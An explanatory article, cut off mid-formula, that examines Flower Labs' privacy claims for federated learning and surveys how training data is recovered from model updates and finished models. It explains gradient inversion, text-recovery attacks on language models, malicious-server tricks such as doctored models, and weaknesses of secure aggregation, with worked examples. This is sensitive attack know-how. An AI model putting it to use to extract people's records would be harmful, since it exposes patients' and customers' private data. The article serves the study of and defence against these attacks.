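# Flower Labs' privacy claims and the limits of federated learning's protections

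## What does Flower Labs claim about privacy?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several data holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without gathering their data in one place. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back the changes to the model instead of the records. Flower Labs, a startup that came out of the University of Cambridge, makes Flower, a widely used open-source framework for federated learning, and sells services around it. The company presents federated learning as a way to use sensitive data without exposing it. Most of its claims concern where the data is kept, but privacy also depends on what someone can infer from the information that leaves and on who can check.

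### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, which Flower Labs' beginner tutorial, *What is Federated Learning?*, explains step by step. A central server sends the current model to some or all of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data, perhaps for one pass through the data or only a few steps. The client then sends back a model update, which is either the full set of changed weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the gradients accumulated during training, which show how far and in which direction each weight should move. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the next round begins.

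The basic rule for combining them is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2016. If K clients take part, and client k trains on n_k examples and returns weights w_k, the new model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

For example, a single model weight might be 0.50 when the server sends the model out. A clinic trains on 10 patient records and returns 0.72, while a hospital trains on 100 records and returns 0.39. The new value is (10 × 0.72 + 100 × 0.39) / 110 = 0.42. A plain average would be about 0.56 and would give each clinic record ten times the influence of each hospital record.

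No patient record left the clinic or the hospital, but their updates revealed to the server that the clinic's ten records pushed this weight up by 0.22 and the hospital's pushed it down by 0.11. In the plain version of the method, the server receives the same information about every other weight in the model, in every round. Reconstruction attacks are possible because these figures are derived from the records.

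### The company and its claims

Daniel Beutel, Taner Topal and Nicholas Lane, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, founded Flower Labs. Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company was founded in 2023 and is based in London and Hamburg. Beutel, Topal and others had already described the Flower framework in a 2020 paper. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* lists JPMorgan, Britain's National Health Service and the payments bank Banking Circle among Flower's users, and puts the company's funding at $23.6 million.

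Flower Labs' founders originally claimed that raw data stays in place, writing in *Meet Flower, the Friendly Federated Learning Framework*, their launch text for the startup accelerator Y Combinator, that "the data stays where it is" and that "the data never moves". This accurately describes ordinary federated training, though it does send out model updates, which the founders euphemistically call "the insights from the learning process".

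The company argues from this that regulated data becomes usable. The tutorial lists fifteen privacy regimes, from Europe's GDPR to Australia's, that hinder central data collection, and presents federated learning as a solution. It suggests that hospitals could jointly train a cancer detector, and banks a fraud detector. Beutel gave The Innovator the working example of Banking Circle, which must store its European and American data locally but can use both with Flower to train models that detect money laundering. Flower Labs' sales page, *The industry standard to deploy Federated AI*, goes further and says that Flower has everything required for "fully compliant" systems. It supports this claim with audit logging and an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how the company manages information security. Neither affects what a model update reveals about the training data. The European Data Protection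 Supervisor's briefing on federated learning, *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), makes the weaker claim that keeping raw data local "mitigates privacy risks".

Flower Intelligence, which the company released as a preview in March 2025, is for running models and involved no training at launch. An app built on it runs a language model on the user's own device where it can. When the device is too weak or the model too big, the app can send the job to the Flower Confidential Remote Compute service if the user allows it. According to the launch post, Flower Labs' *Flower Intelligence*, this happens "without compromising privacy, security or performance". A company engineer, Lindskog-Munzing (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, wrote that data "never leaves" the device, and in the same sentence described encrypted queries leaving it when the app needs more computing power. These statements can both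 be true because the remote option is off until a developer switches it on. Once it is on, the user's prompt can leave the device, and its safety then depends on encryption and hardware.

The hardware is a trusted execution environment, which isolates running code and can attest to outsiders which code it runs. It is meant to prevent even the server's operator from reading the prompt. *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval*, a Flower Labs paper by Stripelis, Foley and colleagues (2026), assumes that the hardware works correctly and excludes side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect traces of a computation. The two papers it cites there both report successful attacks on Intel's version of such hardware.

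The paper's own test system also shows how loosely "local" can be used. Four clients each held a collection of public documents, with PubMed and Wikipedia among the collections. For every question, each client sent its eight most relevant passages to the server, which merged them and passed them to a language model. The paper describes this as preserving data locality. The full collections stayed with the clients, but passages from them went to the server, where only the protected hardware was there to prevent the server's operator from reading them.

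Two further claims are about control more than secrecy. For Collective-1, a model announced in March 2025, Flower's partner Vana promised that individuals would keep "complete ownership and control over their information". Flower sells Endeavor, its 2026 language model, under the slogan "Frontier AI, under your control". Ownership and control determine who may decide what happens to data or a model. Even if a person owns their data and earns money from it, a model trained on it can still reveal some of it.

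### Where the caveat appears

Flower Labs also teaches two short courses with DeepLearning.AI, Andrew Ng's online teaching company. In the privacy lesson, which is part of a free course, the instructor clearly and correctly tells students that federated learning "by itself does not guarantee data privacy", since updates can leak information, and that additions such as secure aggregation or differential privacy can help.

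Few customers will come across the warning by chance. A buyer could read Flower Labs' home page, sales page and tutorial without learning that an update can reveal data. The home page, in the version that advertised the company's April 2026 summit, described the product as the industry standard and quoted a user from a medical project on "privacy-preserving and scalable AI solutions". It promoted the courses further down but left out the warning. The sales page offers "privacy-preserving, scalable Federated Learning" and doesn't mention updates either. The tutorial has a paragraph on differential privacy near its end, but the company calls the technique "an optimization", which a beginner could easily take to mean a refinement of something already private.

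### Spreading the work and keeping data at its source

The company's language models raise a separate difficulty, because "federated" can refer to two things that need not occur together. The first is distributing the computation, so that groups of processors in different places each train a copy of the model and synchronise only occasionally, which ordinary internet links can handle. The second is leaving private data with its holders throughout training. A team can distribute the computation using only public text, by splitting a dataset between sites. This tests whether training works over slow connections, but it cannot show that the method protects privacy, because no private data is involved.

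FlowerLLM was a 1.3-billion-parameter model from March 2024. In *Introducing FlowerLLM*, Lane, Sani and Iacob (2024) presented it as a way to reach sensitive data in "corporations, hospitals, cars, phones". They marked two rival methods as unable to handle private data and said their own method could maintain privacy "when carefully performed". They did not name the data they had trained the model on.

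Two months later, *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) named its data sources as C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the public web, and The Pile, a public collection of texts. To imitate separate owners, the researchers divided The Pile by type of text, with court opinions in one part and medical papers in another, as if publishers from different fields were working together. The machines were in different countries, but the data holders were simulated. The paper also argues that federated training makes a model less likely to memorise and leak training data because it brings in fresh data, but its experiments cover the mix of data, partial participation and model size, and do not test for leakage.

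That work introduced Photon, the company's system for training language models this way. *Photon*, a conference paper by Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest account of it. The engineering is impressive. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, four sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra each trained on eight high-end processors, with the server in England. The resulting model predicted text better than one trained conventionally with the same computing resources (a perplexity of 13.8 against 16.6, where lower is better). Assuming a connection of 10 gigabits per second, *Photon* estimates that the system would reach equal quality in 95.6 hours, against 147.9 for conventional training.

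The data was again C4, shuffled and split into 64 equal shards for the clients. The Pile was used for tests on mixed sources. The paper says the design complies with privacy constraints because "it doesn't move data", but the experiments used no private data. Secure aggregation is available "if needed", and adding noise for differential privacy is one of several optional steps before a client returns its update.

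Two details of Photon's design matter to anyone who would use it on confidential text. First, the timings above assume that clients pass updates directly to one another in a ring. Sani and colleagues note that privacy restrictions may forbid this, leaving a central server as the only option. With four clients, this would probably slow training only slightly, since communication took about a tenth of an hour. Second, Photon does not require data to stay on the machine that holds it. A client may stream its text over the internet from a "private data silo", and the earlier paper describes data owners sending raw text to trusted partners of their choice who have the processors.

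The company's blog conflates the two achievements. In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and Lane (2025) invite readers to imagine universities and companies training one model "without ever sharing their private information". The results that follow come from C4 and The Pile, and from a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of web text, Python code, mathematics and synthetic text.

### Collective-1

Collective-1 is the exception because its makers set out to use personal data. Vana runs a network of "DataDAOs", pools of data whose members vote on its use. Its co-founder Anna Kazlauskas compared such a pool to a labour union in an interview, CoinDesk's *Anna Kazlauskas* (2025). According to Vana, the network held messages, health and sleep measurements, locations and car telemetry. *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's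 Center for Security and Emerging Technology about a Wired article on the project, says that the model combined public and private data. The more exact figures, 7 billion parameters and private data from over a million users, come from a promoter of the project, Kazlauskas, whose post Raymond relayed in *Vana announces first Collective Owned AI model*.

That data had left Vana's users before any training began, because they upload it, as MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* explains. Flower Labs' *Using Vana and Flower Together* (2025) describes a plan in which each pool would act as a client and train locally, and the server would ideally combine the updates inside trusted hardware. That would at least have kept the data within the pools. But in April 2025 one pool approved a different arrangement, with 99.4% of the vote. The proposal, rDataDAO's *Approve Data License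 Sale to Flower AI (VRC-15 Compliant)*, offered a "limited, revocable" licence to part of its data for training Collective-1, and its next steps included "Deliver dataset to Flower AI". If the pool did this, the data went to the company building the model, which is the transfer that federated learning is meant to avoid. Revoking the licence would be only a partial remedy, since withdrawing a dataset does not undo training that has already happened.

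The same proposal called Collective-1 an open-source model. It is unclear whether anyone ever published its weights. Flower Labs' current catalogue, *Flower Models*, lists only Lizzy and Endeavor.

### Lizzy and Endeavor

In April 2026, Flower Labs announced Lizzy 7B, a small open-weight model for British use, in *Lizzy-7B* (2026). The company's product page links the model to years of research into decentralised training. However, the data for its main training stage was public. Flower Labs' *Lizzy Training and Evaluation* lists large public collections of text, code and mathematics.

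Endeavor 1.0 followed on 1 September 2026, and version 1.1 added image understanding later in the year. Flower Labs' documentation, *Endeavor*, says that the company started from leading open-weight models, carried over British knowledge from Lizzy, and added further pre-training and post-training. Neither the documentation nor the launch post, Flower Labs' *Introducing Endeavor 1.0*, says that the company trained Endeavor on federated private data. The nearest thing is FlowerBench, a set of evaluation tasks that run inside customers' own systems and whose sanitised results helped to guide post-training. Tech.eu reports that licensed customers can train the model on data that stays where it is, but this is optional training after purchase, not part of how Flower Labs developed Endeavor.

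Endeavor's privacy claim rests on private deployment, which lets a customer run the model on its own machines. Flower Labs' *Endeavor 1.1* describes this as a way to "Keep the model and workloads in your environment". This protects a bank or ministry that worries about sending documents to an outside provider, and it is easier to understand than federated learning, but it comes only with self-hosting. Customers of the managed service send their prompts to Flower Labs, and the European option in version 1.1 changes which processors handle them. The documentation also mentions an "upstream provider route" for requests, which suggests that another company may process some of them.

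Private deployment protects what a customer types into the model, but it doesn't limit what the model can reveal about its training data. If a bank hosts Endeavor itself, trains it further on client files and then shares the updates or the finished model with partners, it may also be sharing information from those files.

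## What can be learned from the updates and the finished model?

A bank that joins federated training shares a model update in every round, and its data helps shape the finished model. Researchers have recovered training data from both updates and finished models. An update exposes the bank to whoever receives it, usually the server, while the finished model may expose it to anyone who can use the model.

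### Why an update carries data

A neural network consists of layers. The simplest kind, a linear layer, computes $y = Wx + b$, where x is the input, W a table of weights and b a list of further adjustable numbers called biases. If L is the model's error, the gradients for row i of the layer are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\,x$$

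The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient. The update contains both gradients, so the server can recover the input by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient.

A patient with two hospital admissions and five prescriptions gives the input (2, 5). If the bias gradient is 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5), and the server can divide that by 0.3 to recover (2, 5) exactly, without any prior knowledge of the patient.

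If the same batch includes a second patient, with an input of (4, 1) and a bias gradient of 0.1, that patient adds (0.4, 0.1) to the weight gradient. The server receives the total weight gradient, (1.0, 1.6), and the total bias gradient, 0.4. Dividing the first by the second gives (2.5, 4.0), which matches neither patient's input. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them would give the same result.

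Blending protects less than this example suggests, because a real layer has hundreds or thousands of rows, and each mixes the same records in different proportions. Many attacks work by separating the mixed records. The layer's position also matters, because x is the actual record only in the first layer and is the network's internal representation of the record in later ones.

### Searching for the data

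When division fails, an attacker can guess and correct. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method, now called gradient inversion. The server already has the model, F, with weights W. It makes up a random input x′ and label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and compares this with the gradient g that the client sent. It then adjusts x′ and y′ to shrink the difference, and repeats. The aim is to find

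$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, \ell(F(x', W),\, y')}{\partial W} - g \right\rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the training error. Zhu and colleagues recovered nearly identical pictures from ResNet-56, an image classifier, and mostly correct sentences from BERT, an early language model. They had made things easy for themselves: the models had random, untrained weights, and they had altered ResNet to make its gradients smoother.

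Two papers improved the attack in 2020. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker often doesn't need to search for the label, because for a single example in an ordinary classifier, the last layer's gradient has a different sign for the correct class than for all the others. Jonas Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead of their exact values and favoured images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. Their attack also worked on trained networks.

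### Recovering text

Researchers took longer to find ways to recover text, because their searches moved in small steps and there are no intermediate values between one word and the next. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) exploits the fact that text is made of discrete units. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each as a vector, a list of d numbers. Every row of the relevant gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors for the client's own tokens. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, these sums all lie in a thin slice of the space of possible vectors, and a token that the client didn't use will almost certainly lie outside it.

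The attacker can therefore test the whole vocabulary at each position and keep the tokens that fit. For models that process text from left to right, the attacker then builds sentences one token at a time, checking each extension against the gradient of the next layer. On LLaMA-2 7B, where d is 4,096, this attack recovered nearly all the text in batches of 128 short texts. On GPT-2, where d is 768, it mostly failed at that batch size. Larger models usually have a larger d, so they leak more under this attack.

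The yes-or-no test depends on precise numbers, so rounding can break it. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the test with a search that moves candidate vectors towards the slice. They recovered 94.5% of the tokens from Gemma-3-4B, a 2025 Google model, with gradients rounded to 16 bits and four texts in the batch, while the older method recovered none. They also had some success with a model that reads the whole text at once, which gives the attacker no left-to-right order to follow.

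In all these attacks, the server is the attacker. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a fellow client. That client never sees another client's update, but it receives the shared model before and after each round. The difference reveals the average update, and the client can subtract its own contribution to get the average of everyone else's. Hiding individual updates from the server would not prevent this.

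The attack builds candidate sentences from the tokens that left traces in the averaged gradient, then checks whether each candidate's gradient is part of that average. Subtracting the gradient of each confirmed sentence makes the rest easier to find. In one test on Pythia-160M, a small research model, four other clients contributed 32 sentences each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word. Repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, with no false positives, even though the batch far exceeded the older method's limit of d tokens.

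Recovery fell towards zero as the researchers added more text, and the full attack suits only one family of model designs. Shrikanth and colleagues also report that DAGER recovered no exact sentences in any of their tests, even in small batches, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in Petrov and colleagues' paper. The two teams' use of different models may explain the discrepancy, but the comparison is still a poor measure of how much the new attack improves on DAGER.

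### Adapters and malicious servers

Organisations often fine-tune a large model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices called adapters, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The update then contains far fewer numbers, which helps privacy somewhat. Petrov and colleagues still recovered about 94–95% of the text from LLaMA-2 adapters of rank 256, but their method works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, and many adapters have a rank of 64 or less. At that rank, it could recover a sentence or two.

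*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on adapters in an image model, ViT-Small. The server follows the protocol but chooses the model's design beforehand, adding trainable position markers to the layers. The markers' gradients help show where each part of a picture belongs. The attacker also needs an image generator trained on similar pictures. With four images in a batch, the markers raised the reconstructions' structural similarity to the originals from 0.13 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. When clients took two to eight training steps before reporting, similarity stayed below 0.24. The paper calls this server honest-but-curious, the usual term for one that follows the rules but studies what it receives, which seems generous given that the server picks a design that leaks more.

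A malicious server goes further and alters the model's weights to extract data. In the example of the two patients, the records blended because both affected the same row. If the server chooses weights that make the row respond only to the first patient, the second contributes nothing, and division again returns the first patient's record, (2, 5). Franziska Boenisch and colleagues used this principle in an attack they describe in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*. They tuned the first layer so that individual records in a batch would each activate a separate row, according to *SoK*, a review of gradient inversion by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024). The method works only on simple networks.

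*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extends malicious-server attacks to adapters. The server tampers with both the frozen model and the adapters. The frozen layers then pass tokens through almost unchanged, and altered position codes make each column of an adapter's gradient carry mainly one token. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens, and the server recovers the rest from adapters in other layers. A low rank is therefore little protection against a server that can tamper with the whole model.

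The recovery rates below are not directly comparable, since they measure different things.

| Attack | Attacker | Model | Batch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server | LLaMA-2 7B | 128 short texts | 98–99.7% of tokens |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server | Gemma-3-4B | 8 texts of 16 tokens | 92% of tokens |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server | EmbeddingGemma-300M | 16 texts of 16 tokens | 60% of tokens |
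| Shrikanth and colleagues | Fellow client | Pythia-160M | 128 sentences from 4 clients | 78% of sentences, exactly |
| Badiya and colleagues | Server that chooses the design | ViT-Small with adapters | 4 images | Similarity of 0.63 out of 1 |
| Sami and colleagues | Malicious server | RoBERTa-base with adapters | 8 texts of 16 tokens | 98–100% of tokens |
| Sami and colleagues | Malicious server | RoBERTa-base with adapters | 64 texts of 16 tokens | 42–52% of tokens |

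A malicious server risks being caught if someone inspects the model. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that clients can run on the weights before training, and argues that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat. Sami and colleagues did not try to keep their poisoned model accurate, so an attentive client might notice the attack. But they point out that phones often train overnight with nobody watching, and that the attack needs only one round.

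### How realistic are the attacks?

Clients can't detect an attack by an honest-but-curious server, so the dispute over these attacks is about whether they work outside the laboratory. In 2021 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues pointed out that the strongest image attacks of the time assumed that the attacker knew the labels and certain averages that the network computes from each batch. A client doesn't have to reveal either. However, attackers can often infer the labels from the gradient, which makes that part of the objection weaker.

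Du and colleagues went further and concluded that gradient inversion is "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They scored each reconstruction by its perceptual distance from the original image and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For four small images, one attack scored 0.02 when the client took one training step before sending its update, 0.12 after two steps, and 0.25 after eight. Large batches and high resolutions also defeated the attacks, and models became harder to attack as training went on. Even fairly good reconstructions could miss important details. For example, the attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

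These strong results should reassure anyone worried about photographs on phones, but Du and colleagues tested only image attacks that search for a matching gradient. Attacks on text can remain much more effective after extra local steps. Petrov and colleagues recovered about 95% of the tokens from a GPT-2 client that had trained for 40 steps, making ten passes over 16 film reviews in batches of four. A higher learning rate reduced this to 84%. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that researchers have underestimated the threat to language models. Their attack accounts for dropout, the common practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

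The most exposed realistic setting is therefore a small group of organisations that fine-tunes a language model on short texts and sends unprotected updates. Federations of hospitals or data centres typically involve five to ten clients in a round, according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025). Shrikanth and colleagues' test had five, including the attacker. Hospitals and banks are also the intended customers in Flower Labs' tutorial, though attacking a fraud detector trained on tables of transactions would require a different method from the ones above.

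### Was this record in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the model trained on it. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, the answer could reveal a diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to fit the records they trained on better than others. In the simplest version, the attacker runs the record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below some threshold. Better versions compare the error with that of similar models trained without the record, because some records are easy for any model to predict.

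Average accuracy is a misleading way to judge such an attack. Suppose an attacker tests 10,100 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. Attack A flags 60% of the members but also 40% of everyone else. That is 60 members and 4,000 non-members, so a flag is weak evidence that someone was in the data. Attack B flags only 5% of the members, but also only 0.01% of the others. It flags six people, five of whom were in the data.

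Averaged over members and non-members, A is right 60% of the time and B about 52%, barely better than guessing. Yet B seriously breaches five people's privacy. Researchers therefore measure what share of members an attack identifies (its true-positive rate) when it wrongly labels very few non-members as members (a low false-positive rate).

Federated learning gives this attacker more information than a finished model would. In 2019 Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr studied what participants can learn over many rounds. A client receives a series of models and can test each one on the record in question. The server can also examine each client's updates separately, which may show whose record it is. An active attacker can push the shared model towards a larger error on that record, then watch whether the error quickly falls again, as it will if another client has the record and trains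 on it.

Membership inference works much less well on large language models. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested several attacks on the Pythia models, which were trained on a huge public collection of text, and found that most barely beat random guessing. One likely reason is that each document is used only once or a few times in training, among billions of words. A hospital that fine-tunes a model with several passes over a few thousand notes can't count on the same protection. Adapters may help a little. Badiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which membership inference became less successful as the adapters' effective rank fell.

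### What the finished model reveals

Even if nobody could learn anything from the updates, the finished model might still reveal training data. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of privacy. Protecting the updates gives "input privacy", while "output privacy" means that the trained model doesn't give away its data. A system can have one without the other. CDEI and NIST warn that trained models are vulnerable "even when the training process is completely protected".

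Keeping the data in separate places does not change this. Suppose that each client takes one training step on all its records, and that g_k is the average gradient over client k's n_k records. With a step size of η, federated averaging gives

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w - \eta\, g_k) = w - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The sum on the right is the average gradient over everyone's records. The result is exactly the model the server would have produced with all the data in one place, so it leaks just as much. If clients take more steps between rounds, the model will differ somewhat and may memorise more or less, but it has still learned from the same records.

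Language models can repeat some of those records word for word. CDEI and NIST point to work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training text from GPT-2. They had the model generate large amounts of text, then picked out the passages to which it assigned unusually high probability. Hundreds were verbatim copies of training text, some with people's names and contact details. Other researchers have extracted training pictures from image generators and classifiers.

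In 2025, Yingqi Hu and colleagues tried to extract personal details from a model fine-tuned with federated learning on Chinese legal documents. One participant prompted the shared model with phrases from its own files and collected the personal details in the responses. In the best case, it recovered more than half of the details that appeared only in other participants' files. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most vulnerable. The participant did not need to see anyone else's updates, because every participant receives the shared model.

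## How much do Flower's secure aggregation and differential privacy protect?

Flower includes two defences against these attacks. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much one person's or one client's data can change the result. Flower (2024) built both into version 1.8 of the framework, but neither is on by default, so the server can read every update unless a developer adds the relevant components.

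### How the server adds updates it cannot read

Flower offers SecAgg, a protocol from Kallista Bonawitz and colleagues at Google, and SecAgg+, a cheaper variant from 2020. Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols* divides SecAgg+ into four stages:

1. **Setup.** The server sends out the settings, and each client returns a public key.
2. **Share keys.** The server passes the public keys around. Any two paired clients can now derive the same secret, which the server can't. Each client also splits its private key into shares and sends them, encrypted, to other clients.
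3. **Collect masked vectors.** Each client trains, uses the secrets to generate random-looking numbers called masks, adds them to its update and sends the result.
4. **Unmask.** The clients send the server the shares it needs to remove any leftover masks from the sum.

In a simplified case, three clients hold the values 12, 30 and 7, and only the last two digits of any result count (arithmetic modulo 100). Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 15, and clients 2 and 3 share 60. In each pair, the first client adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

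$$12 + 40 + 15 = 67, \qquad 30 - 40 + 60 = 50, \qquad 7 - 15 - 60 = -68 \equiv 32$$

The server receives 67, 50 and 32, which add up to 149, or 49 modulo 100. This is the true sum because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server learns nothing from the 67 alone, since with suitable masks any value could have produced it.

If client 3 loses its connection before sending its number, the server has 67 + 50 = 117, which is 17 modulo 100, and nothing cancels the masks 15 and 60. The other clients then send their shares of client 3's private key. The server rebuilds the key, works out the two masks and subtracts them. This gives 17 − 75 = −58, which is 42 modulo 100, the sum of 12 and 30.

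This is risky because client 3's message may only be late. If it then arrived, the server could remove the masks and read the 7. Each client therefore adds a second mask, left out of the example. It generates this mask from a random seed, which it also splits into shares for the other clients. The other clients give the server shares of a client's key if that client dropped out, or shares of its seed if it finished, but never both.

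In the real protocol, each client masks its number of training examples along with its weighted model, according to Flower's *SecAggPlusWorkflow*. The server can then calculate the weighted average without learning how much data each client has.

The number of shares and the reconstruction threshold, which is how many shares it takes to rebuild a key, set the balance between privacy and robustness. Suppose five hospitals each split their key into five shares, keeping one and giving one to each of the others. With a threshold of three, the round can still finish if two hospitals drop out, but three hospitals could pool their shares and rebuild another's key. Raising the threshold to five prevents anyone from rebuilding a key without its owner, but the round then fails if even one hospital drops out after sharing its keys.

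### Salvia's limits

Flower's first version of secure aggregation was Salvia, described in *Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning in Flower* (Li, de Gusmão and colleagues, 2022). Two of the paper's four authors, Beutel and Lane, co-founded Flower Labs. In the paper's simulations, each client split its secrets into 51 shares with a threshold of 26. The paper cites a proof that, with those settings, the protocol tolerates 5% of clients dropping out and another 5% being corrupt, with about a one in a trillion chance that security fails. Each client's workload stayed flat as the number of clients grew from 100 to 500, because each client dealt only with its neighbours.

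That guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server, also called semi-honest. A malicious server could tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it had finished, then try to collect shares of both secrets. Stricter versions of SecAgg make clients check signatures on the list of who is online, which requires extra messages.

Li and colleagues also generated the masks with Python's standard random function. That function is unsuitable for cryptographic masks because it is designed for simulations, and anyone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. Flower's public documentation does not identify the generator in current use, and Flower's *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to secure aggregation between February and July 2026. A bank that plans to rely on secure aggregation should ask Flower which generator it uses.

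### JPMorgan's one-shot protocol

SecAgg+ needs several exchanges per round, and a client can drop out during any of them. JPMorgan's AI researchers wrote a protocol for Flower in which each participant sends only one message. Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot* says the protocol now ships with the framework.

Each client generates its mask from a short secret seed, using a generator for which the sum of the masks equals the mask generated from the sum of the seeds. Multiplying by 7 has the same property, though it would provide no security. With seeds of 3, 5 and 4, the three clients from the earlier example have masks of 21, 35 and 28, so they send 33, 65 and 35. They also send shares of their seeds through the server to a committee, which can consist of other clients. The committee's answers let the server rebuild only the total of the seeds, 12. The server calculates 7 × 12 = 84 and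 subtracts it from the clients' total of 133, leaving 49. If a client drops out before sending anything, the server has no mask to remove for it.

JPMorgan tested the protocol with ten clients on a public dataset of credit card fraud. Flower says the model converged as expected and the protocol ran faster than the best method of 2019. Flower's account includes no timings, accuracy figures, dropout rates or threat model.

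The design matches one in *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), and Karthikeyan also led the work for Flower. The *OPA* protocol withstands malicious participants, including the server, if fewer than a third of the committee are corrupt or drop out. A committee of ten could tolerate three such members. If Flower's version keeps this property, it offers stronger protection than Salvia's semi-honest model.

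### Attacks on the sum

Even a perfect protocol gives the server the sum, and a malicious server can influence what goes into it. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the real model to one target and a doctored model, which always produces gradients of zero, to everyone else. In the earlier example, the clients holding 12 and 30 would contribute zero, so the sum would be the third client's 7.

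This attack works however many clients take part. A stealthier version alters the model so that a few of its weights change during training only if the target's data has some property, such as containing a particular record. Both versions depend on clients not noticing that they have received different models. Clients could detect the attack by comparing short fingerprints of their models over a channel the server does not control.

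Comparing models would not stop the attack in *Robbing the Fed*, by Liam Fowl and colleagues, because every client can receive the same model. The server adds a layer that sorts records by some measurable property. For the two patients from the previous section, with inputs of (2, 5) and (4, 1), that property could be the total number of admissions and prescriptions, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. One row of the layer responds to totals above 4, so both patients affect it, and its gradients are (1.0, 1.6) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. The next row responds only to totals above 6, and its gradients are (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3. Subtracting the second row's gradients from the first's leaves (0.4, 0.1) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (4, 1), the second patient's record. The attack uses the sum of the clients' gradients,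 so it works whether or not the patients were at the same hospital.

Pasquini and colleagues object that the attacker must know roughly how the property is distributed to choose the cut-offs, and that putting such a layer at the front of the network is unworkable for many image models. Clients who inspect the design could also spot the layer.

A server that follows the protocol can learn something too. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a server could tell which of two candidate updates a client had submitted. It often could, even after a single round. The other clients' updates act as noise, but they hide little when an update has very many weights. Suppose the candidates differ on each weight by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. One weight gives almost no evidence, but over a million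 weights with independent noise, the difference adds up to √1,000,000 / 100 = 10 standard deviations, which makes the answer practically certain.

The result assumes that the server knows two candidate updates, which few real servers would. But it undermines the common belief that having many clients is enough protection. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) also reports that a passive server can often attribute confidential information to a particular client.

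Not everyone has concluded that noise is necessary. *FPLIER* (2026), which describes a federated method for analysing gene activity, relies on secure aggregation alone and uses experiments to find settings that "appear sufficiently safe in practice". Such experiments can show that known attacks fail under those settings, but they can't rule out that better attacks would succeed.

### Differential privacy

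Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on which attack someone tries. Flower's *Differential Privacy* uses the standard definition. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M, such as training with noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set A of possible results,

$$P[M(D_1) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D_2) \in A] + \delta$$

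Under differential privacy, including one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a record was in the data, then, ignoring δ, the result can raise that to at most 73% if ε is 1, 99.8% if ε is 6 and 99.995% if ε is 10. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less.

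Training achieves this in two steps. Clipping first limits the length of each update: with a limit of 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The server then averages the updates and adds random noise to every weight. In Flower, the noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{z\,S}{m}$$

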